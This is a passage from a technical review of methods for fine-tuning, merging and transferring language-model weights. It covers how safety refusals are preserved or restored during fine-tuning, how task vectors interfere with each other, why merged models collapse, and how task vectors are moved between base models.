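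SPF recalculates the safety directions at every step. The few directions that matter for refusal may change as the weights change, so SPF could work even without a fixed safety subspace. SPF also keeps any task update that agrees with the safety gradient, so it may train the model to refuse more. After maths training with SPF, Mistral answered 1.8% of harmful requests, down from 23.6% before any fine-tuning. A test of over-refusal would show whether the model had become better at recognising harmful requests or just more likely to refuse.

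Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, accept that safety is spread across the original weights but argue that a change of coordinates can concentrate it. A change that affects two weights equally needs two numbers to describe it, for example, but only one if the axes turn by 45 degrees. Their method, WSR-Tune, chooses new axes from a model's activations on harmful prompts and refusals:

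W̃ = WU

The columns of U are the singular vectors of these activations. WSR-Tune then freezes the entries of W̃ that matter most for safety and trains the rest.

After ordinary fine-tuning, a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B had a vulnerability score of 53.8, averaged over direct harmful requests and three jailbreak methods. Freezing the 10% of original weights most relevant to safety reduced the score to 34.0, and freezing 50% reduced it to 18.4. Freezing only 10% of the entries in the new coordinates reduced it to 14.7. A search among the original weights can therefore miss structure that another basis reveals, but these results don't show that the frozen entries affect only safety.

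*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "safety subspace" differently, to mean the directions in which weights can change without affecting a layer's outputs on harmful prompts. The paper restricts fine-tuning to those directions. This avoids having to find where safety is stored, but it limits learning if ordinary prompts activate the same directions as harmful ones, as Ponkshe and colleagues found that maths prompts do.

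### What follows for projection and addition

Ponkshe and colleagues' results count most directly against methods that use the alignment update to decide which fine-tuning changes to keep, such as Safe LoRA. If maths and other skills use the same directions as safety, this kind of filter limits how much a model can learn but does not reliably separate harmful learning from useful learning. In the earlier test of Safe LoRA, the model lost nearly all of its new maths skill, which fits this prediction.

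These results don't rule out restoring safety by adding a whole safety vector, as RESTA does. This can work even if safety has no directions of its own, as long as the vector as a whole raises refusal enough without damaging other abilities too much. Suppose a safety vector at full strength raises a model's refusal score by 4 and lowers its skill score by 1, and both effects are proportional to strength. If fine-tuning reduced the refusal score by 2, adding the vector at half strength would restore it and lower the skill score by 0.5.

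If safety and skills share directions, that cost is unlikely to be zero, but the measurements don't predict its size. Shared directions are compatible with both RESTA's small cost in its original experiments and its much larger cost in the LSSF comparison.

*AsFT* (2025) reports that harmful updates are closer to perpendicular to the difference between aligned and unaligned weights than random updates are. In RESTA's algebra, lost safety is movement backwards along the safety vector. But if harmful training mostly moves the weights in other directions, adding the vector compensates for the damage instead of reversing it. The two studies may have used different unaligned models, however, so their vectors may differ.

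LSSF and ProFS are harder to compare with Ponkshe and colleagues' results because they choose directions differently. Ponkshe and colleagues rank directions by how much the weights changed, but a small change can have a large effect on refusal. LSSF and ProFS use activations on harmful or toxic text, which may identify more relevant directions. LSSF restored refusals with little loss of skill, so a small part of the safety vector can be enough to restore them. But other parts of the vector could also matter, and the small part could affect skills that the tests didn't measure.

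Researchers could test this by applying Ponkshe and colleagues' mixed-data test to the directions chosen by LSSF or SPF. They would remove those directions from an update trained on both maths and harmful examples, then measure maths accuracy, harmful answers and over-refusal. The controls could be random directions and directions chosen in the same way for a harmless behaviour, such as always giving one fixed reply. If harmful answers fell much more than maths accuracy, and the controls showed no such difference, that would be good evidence that the directions separate safety from maths. If both fell together, these few directions would not be specific to safety.

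Researchers should also test the part of the safety vector that LSSF leaves out. They could add α(I − P)δ_safe instead of LSSF's αPδ_safe, scaled to the same length, and check whether it also restores refusals. If it does, safety isn't confined to the small subspace, even if that subspace is the most efficient place to edit it. Repeating both tests after fine-tuning on several other tasks would show whether the directions stay useful as the model changes.

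## Tests of when weight changes stop adding up

Adding task vectors works less well as their number grows. In CLIP experiments by Ilharco and colleagues, adding two vectors preserved on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate fine-tuned models, while adding all eight preserved at most 91.2%. However, one of their graphs shows average accuracy rising as they add vectors, and they conclude that more vectors make better multi-task models.

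The curve rises because it always averages over all eight tasks, whichever vectors the model contains. The largest pre-trained CLIP model, for example, has about 69% of the specialists' accuracy before any vectors are added. If adding two vectors raises their own tasks to 98.9% and leaves the other six at 69%, the average over all eight is roughly 76%. With all eight vectors, the average is 91%, even though the typical task does worse than it did when its vector was one of only two. The curve therefore mostly reflects how many tasks the model covers rather than how well the vectors combine.

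Ilharco and colleagues found, using vectors for handwritten digits and satellite images, that a high learning rate in fine-tuning also harms the sum of two vectors more than it harms the separate models. A likely reason is that higher rates change the weights more, and as the changes get larger, the cross term between them grows faster than their separate effects.

Developers who publish a model usually choose the learning rate that suits that model alone. Ilharco and colleagues suspect this practice explains some of their uneven results with public language models. For each of four text-classification tasks, they searched 427 public T5 models for the best vector to add to their own fine-tuned model. The average score rose only from 78.1 to 78.6.

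### Measuring interference directly

Benchmark accuracy is a blunt test of whether effects add, because an answer can stay correct while the probabilities behind it change. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured interference from those probabilities. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5 models on maths, code, general instructions and safety-related answers. For each pair of task vectors, they built models with the weights

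θ(α, β) = θ₀ + ατ_a + βτ_b

where each scaling coefficient took seven values from 0 to 1.2. Of the 49 models in this grid, 36 contain both vectors. The rest contain one vector or neither, so they show what each vector does alone at every strength used in the merges.

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. Zhu and colleagues predicted the merged model's logits ℓ by adding the separate effects:

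ℓ_predicted(α, β) = ℓ(α, 0) + ℓ(0, β) − ℓ(0, 0)

Suppose a token's logit is 1.0 in the base model, 1.2 with τ_a at half strength, 3.0 with τ_a at full strength and 1.5 with τ_b at full strength. The effect of τ_a is far from linear, since doubling its strength raises the effect from 0.2 to 2.0. If the full-strength effects of τ_a and τ_b add up, the merged model's logit should be 3.0 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 3.5. If it is 4.1 instead, the extra 0.6 is interference. The prediction uses the measured full-strength effect of τ_a, so its non-linearity doesn't count as interference.

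They converted the predicted logits to probabilities and measured how much these differed from the merged model's, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They then divided this by the divergence between the merged model and the base model. A ratio of 5% means the prediction error is a twentieth of the total change. They also scaled all the vectors to the same length, because short vectors can look more additive just by changing the model less.

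| Interference ratio, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Code with maths | Code with safety | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code prompts | 2.5% | 8.5% | 6.0 points |
| Instruction prompts | 1.7% | 9.3% | 7.6 points |
| Safety prompts | 4.2% | 6.2% | 2.0 points |
| Maths prompts | 2.9% | 3.0% | 0.1 points |

The code vector interfered much more with the safety vector than with the maths vector on code prompts, but no more on maths prompts. The interference between two task vectors therefore depends on the input. For comparison, combining a code vector with a random vector of the same length gave an interference ratio of 0.1% to 0.5%.

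The result on maths prompts depends on the measure. The raw divergence from the prediction was 2.4 times as large for code with safety as for code with maths, but the total change was also 2.3 times as large, so the ratio of divergence to total change was nearly the same for both pairs. The table covers only the first token of each answer. Over whole reference solutions to a public set of maths problems, code with safety interfered slightly more than code with maths, by 1.9 points.

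The difference on code prompts also appeared in smaller and larger Qwen models, in Llama-3.1-8B, and after full fine-tuning of the smallest Qwen model. Before training on two new tasks, summarisation and translation, Zhu and colleagues predicted that both would interfere more with safety and general instructions than with maths. All eight comparisons matched this prediction when averaged over six kinds of prompts, but only four did on code prompts alone and only three on maths prompts alone. Summaries of the weights, such as the angles between vectors, didn't predict how much the new pairs would interfere.

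### Interference that a formatted test can miss

Zhu and colleagues trained their LoRA adapters with the Alpaca template, fixed text that surrounds each request. On 60 public code prompts without the template, combining the code and safety adapters caused 6.9 points more interference than combining the code and maths adapters. With the template, the difference on the same prompts fell to 0.3 points. It grew to 12.5 points in ChatML, a format the adapters had never seen, although the researchers had expected other chat formats to hide it too.

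A follow-up, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026), traced the drop to the ratio's denominator. The template made the merged model differ about 13 times as much from the base model, presumably because both adapters had learned to respond to it. The interference didn't shrink, but it became a small share of a much larger change.

Zhu and colleagues therefore warn that a merged model can pass a test in the training format even when the interference remains. Running the code the models wrote for HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, was also inconclusive. The difference was 4.1 points, with a 95% interval from −2.4 to 12.6, which is consistent with either no interference or a lot of it.

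A safety merge is therefore worth testing in several formats, including plain text, unless the developer controls the format of every request. But the ratio measures changes in probabilities, which need not be harmful. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure whether the merged models complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones, so the high ratio for the merge of code with safety doesn't show that it was unsafe.

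### Where to compute the gradient

The simplest first-order account predicts the effect of every task vector from the gradient at the pre-trained weights. In a merge, however, each vector joins weights that other vectors have already changed. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, tested whether this matters. They took a CLIP model fine-tuned on task A and forecast how adding the vector for task B would change its outputs on A's images:

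change in outputs ≈ αJ(θ)τ_B

Here J(θ) contains the gradients of all the outputs at the weights θ. They computed the forecast at both the receiving model, θ_A, and the pre-trained model, θ₀. They then added τ_B to the receiving model at α = 0.2 and measured the cosine similarity between each forecast and the true change.

Over 30 ordered pairs of tasks, forecasts made at the receiving model had a mean cosine of 0.949 with the true change (an angle of about 18 degrees). Forecasts made at the pre-trained model were almost unrelated to the true change, with a mean cosine of 0.122 (about 83 degrees). Hidekel and Raviv also computed the gradient at other points to test whether distance from the receiving model explained the difference.

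| Where they computed the gradient | Distance from θ_A, in lengths of τ_A | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving model, θ_A | 0 | 0.949 |
| Random direction from θ_A | 1 | 0.945 |
| Random direction tilted 45° towards θ₀ | 1 | 0.352 |
| Model fine-tuned on a third task | 1.41 | 0.349 |
| Pre-trained model, θ₀ | 1 | 0.122 |

The forecast failed at points that undid the receiving model's own fine-tuning. Distance wasn't the cause, because the forecast was almost perfect at a random point as far away as the pre-trained model. In the models that Hidekel and Raviv followed through training, most of the change in the gradients came within the first 50 steps, when the weights had moved only a fifth of their final distance.

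This breaks the simplest account's assumption that a vector has the same effect before and after another vector changes the model. For example, in the network f = w₁w₂ with weights 2 and 3, raising w₂ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2. After another vector raises w₁ from 2 to 3, the same change raises the output by 0.3. In CLIP, the size of the effect hardly changed but its direction did, so the gradient at the pre-trained model was nearly useless for predicting interference.

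Adding task vectors can still work when this forecast fails. At α = 0.2, adding another task's vector changed accuracy by only about 0.26 percentage points on average, so the formula got the direction of a small effect wrong. Weight disentanglement requires the effect on other tasks to be negligible, whether or not the gradient at the pre-trained model predicts it.

Even at the receiving model, a single forecast is accurate only for small weight changes. For full-strength merges by plain task arithmetic, the mean cosine fell to 0.72, and accuracy predictions were off by an average of 11.3 percentage points. Using two gradient calculations along the path to the merged model raised the cosine to 0.98 and reduced the error to 3.1 points.

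For methods such as RESTA, this suggests estimating a safety vector's effect on refusal at the damaged model, since gradients from the base model could be misleading. The evidence for language models is more limited, though. In small trials with LoRA, Hidekel and Raviv found that forecasts computed at the pre-trained model were weaker but still partly informative.

### When a merge collapses

A merged model sometimes loses most of a skill that one of its parents had. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on eight text-classification tasks, merged all eight with each of five methods, and measured the percentage of each fine-tuned model's score on its own task that the merged model lost. The table gives the losses for Qwen2.5-7B on four of the tasks.

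| Loss after merging, Qwen2.5-7B | Task arithmetic | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 1.7% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 2.8% | 0.4% | 47.0% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 28.2% | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| Pronouns (WNLI) | 71.4% | 78.6% | 44.6% |

Cao and colleagues conclude that the choice of tasks matters far more than the merging method, because in their statistical tests the task had a highly significant effect on the loss and the method had no significant effect. This fits the last two rows, but the DARE column shows that the method can matter a great deal. On three of the eight base models, DARE's average loss was between 57% and 66%, at least twice that of plain task arithmetic.

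Some of these losses may come from confusion about how to answer. After each of the five methods, the 7B model scored exactly 63.2% on identifying duplicate questions, as it would if it gave every pair of questions the same answer. With task arithmetic, it scored 22.5% on the pronoun test, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Mixed-up labels could explain that score better than lost knowledge.

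To find what predicts a collapse, Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of the eight Qwen2.5-3B models. They compared the losses with four measures of conflict between the weight changes, including cosine similarity and the share of weights that changed in opposite directions in the two models. None correlated significantly with the loss under any merging method. This challenges the reasoning behind TIES, which is designed to resolve opposite signs, although 28 overlapping pairs are too few to show that sign conflicts have no effect.

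The distance between two models' activations on the same inputs was a better predictor, with a significant correlation for every method except DARE. Cao and colleagues also used this distance to choose tasks. In one group of eight models, the worst loss was 70.8%. After they swapped the collapsed task for more compatible ones, the worst loss was 17.8% in one new group and 19.1% in another.

Their theoretical explanation is weaker. If two models' activations are a distance Δ apart, no merged model's activations can be closer than Δ/2 to both. This follows from simple geometry, but it doesn't establish how large Δ can get before the merged model loses a skill. The full theorem also assumes that every weighted average of the models has an equally low training loss, which would rule out the collapse it is meant to explain.

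### Removing interference from a collapsed merge

Zhu's follow-up tested directly whether interference causes collapse. Let h be the activations at some layer. The interference there is

I = h(both vectors) − h(τ_a only) − h(τ_b only) + h(base)

Subtracting I from the merged model's activations while it runs leaves exactly the activations predicted from the separate effects. If interference destroyed the skill, this subtraction should restore it.

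In a small model that had collapsed, removing all the interference just before the output left the score unchanged in all three training runs. In a collapsed 7B model, the same step recovered at most 4% of the lost performance. Removing the interference at every token didn't help either, but changing the scaling coefficient did change the score.

So the prediction from the separate effects had already failed. Even when two effects add perfectly, they can produce a bad model, as in the one-weight example where two fully trained vectors summed to 3 but the best joint answer was 1.5. In such cases, the developer needs smaller or different vectors, and removing only the interaction between them won't help.

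The interference ratio also failed to identify the best merging method. Zhu compared plain addition, trimming, TIES and DARE on collapsed merges, measuring all of them against the same additive prediction. The methods' ratios differed by less than 0.02, while their task scores differed by 0.6 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ranking the methods by the distance between the merged model's activations and the specialists' gave a correct or nearly correct order, which agrees with the correlation Cao and colleagues found.

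This ranking is based on four methods and three training runs, and only one of the three 7B runs met Zhu's criterion for collapse. Zhu makes no claims about safety behaviour. The tests covered skills such as maths and programming, so a merged model that stops refusing harmful requests might fail for a different reason.

The effect of the template also depended on the number of vectors. Inside the training template, the interference ratio was 0.003 with two vectors and 0.82 with six, because the interference grew 111-fold while the total change stayed almost the same. Testing inside the template can therefore miss interference in a merge of two models but show it clearly in a merge of six.

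### Trait strength and coherence

A single task vector can also damage a model if its scaling coefficient λ is too large. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how a trait and output quality change together as λ grows. They edited one layer each of Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by changing the layer's weights directly, adding a LoRA module, or adding a fixed vector to its activations. The traits included power-seeking and psychopathy.

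For each question, they prepared one answer that shows the trait, A₊, and one that shows its opposite, A₋. From the probabilities that the model gives these two answers, they calculated

preference = log [P(A₊) / P(A₋)]

utility = log [u / (1 − u)], where u = P(A₊) + P(A₋)

Suppose an edit lowers the probability of the suitable answer that shows the trait from 0.03 to 0.009, and of the suitable answer that doesn't from 0.01 to 0.001. The odds in favour of the trait rise from 3 to 9, but u, the sum of the two probabilities, falls from 0.04 to 0.01. The edit has strengthened the trait but made the model less likely to give either answer.

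All three kinds of edit gave similar curves. Preference rose almost in a straight line for small λ, then bent and levelled off. Utility was highest near λ = 0 and fell in both directions. Xu and colleagues suggest that a small edit moves the activations along the direction of the trait, while a large one pushes them out of the region that the later layers learned to handle. They describe the damage with a factor D, which is close to 1 for small edits and shrinks for large ones:

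preference = (aλ + b)D(λ) + c

utility = dD(λ) + e

The other letters are constants fitted to the data. In the simple case where a = d = 1, the remaining constants are zero and D(λ) = 1/√(1 + λ²/4), the formulas give these values:

| λ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 0 | 0.89 | 1.41 | 1.79 | 1.94 |
| Utility | 1 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.24 |

The first unit of λ raises preference by 0.89 and lowers utility by 0.11. Increasing λ from 4 to 8 raises preference by only 0.15 and lowers utility by about 0.2. Past a certain strength, increasing λ therefore reduces coherence for almost no gain in the trait.

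The formulas fit the measurements closely, with R² above 0.95 in most cases. But they use separate constants for positive and negative λ, which gives the preference curve nine adjustable parameters. A good fit shows that the curves have this general shape, but is only weak evidence for the explanation in terms of activations. The utility measure is also narrow, because it counts a sensible answer as a failure if it is worded differently.

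The λ at which coherence breaks down depends on the vector, because λ = 1 is only the strength that training produced. For example, doubling a personality vector did little harm, but doubling Gemma's whole alignment vector did a great deal. Xu and colleagues edited one layer at a time and left safety-critical content largely unexplored, so their curves can help researchers decide what to measure when scaling a safety vector, but not which λ to use.

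They also developed SPLIT, a training method that rewards preference while trying to preserve utility. On AxBench, a test of control over concepts in text, SPLIT achieved a higher trait score than the two main alternatives in all six comparisons. It came first in only four of the six on a combined score that includes fluency and instruction following, so it didn't remove the trade-off between preference and utility.

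### Models with different starting weights

Developers often release new base models, and they could save work by adding an old task vector to a new model if this worked. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) subtracted the Llama 3.0 8B base model from its instruction-following version and added the difference to the Llama 3.1 base model. The new model's score on IFEval, the test of precise instructions, rose from 36.4% to 83.3%, above the 80.5% of Meta's own instruction-following version of Llama 3.1. Its GSM8K score rose from 56.6% to 79.8%, below Meta's 86.5%. These tests didn't include refusals.

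To find out when such transfers work, Lin and colleagues used five checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, versions that its developers saved during pre-training. The first three come from general training on web text, and the last two from a later stage with more maths and science. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same maths data and added the resulting vectors to the other checkpoints.

| GSM8K accuracy | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 5 |
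|---|---|---|
| No vector | 24.4% | 65.5% |
| Vector from checkpoint 1 | 32.0% | 19.6% |
| Vector from checkpoint 2 | 39.8% | 17.3% |
| Vector from checkpoint 3 | – | 70.3% |
| Vector from checkpoint 4 | 22.6% | 77.1% |
| Vector from checkpoint 5 | 24.0% | – |
| Fine-tuned directly | 60.4% | 75.5% |

Vectors from the two earliest checkpoints ruined the final model's ability to do maths, although all five checkpoints came from the same pre-training run. The vector from checkpoint 4 worked slightly better than fine-tuning the final model directly. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when two models are close enough that linearly interpolating between their weights keeps the loss low. Coming from the same pre-training run is therefore not enough for transfer to work if too much training separates the two models.

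Transfer also depended on direction. The vector from checkpoint 3 raised checkpoint 4's accuracy from 64.5% to 68.6%, but the vector from checkpoint 4 did not improve checkpoint 3. Lin and colleagues' explanation is that only a capable model can use the transferred change. Another possible reason is that checkpoint 4 could already do much of the maths, so its vector didn't contain what checkpoint 3 still had to learn.

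Models from separate pre-training runs need a further step, because their internal units don't correspond. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) describes a method that reorders the entries of the task vector to match the new model:

θ_new = θ_B + απ(τ)

Here π is the reordering. A developer can find it once for each pair of base models and reuse it for any number of vectors.

A rotation can match each unit with a mixture of several others, while a reordering matches it with exactly one. The rotation-like method in *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment* preserves the task vector's length and rank. In tests on vision models, it worked better when the vector covered only certain attention matrices or a LoRA module than when it covered all the weights. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) extends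 rotation to models that differ in width, depth and pre-training. Its method, THESEUS, chooses the rotations by comparing the two models' activations.

*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* instead leaves the old vector's entries where they are. It uses the receiving model's gradient on a small set of examples to estimate whether each weight should rise or fall, and keeps only the entries whose sign matches the estimate. The forecasts by Hidekel and Raviv also rely on the receiving model's gradient. The experiments on gradient-sign masking included transfers between CLIP-style vision models with different pre-training data, and from the language model T5 to its instruction-trained relative FLAN-T5.
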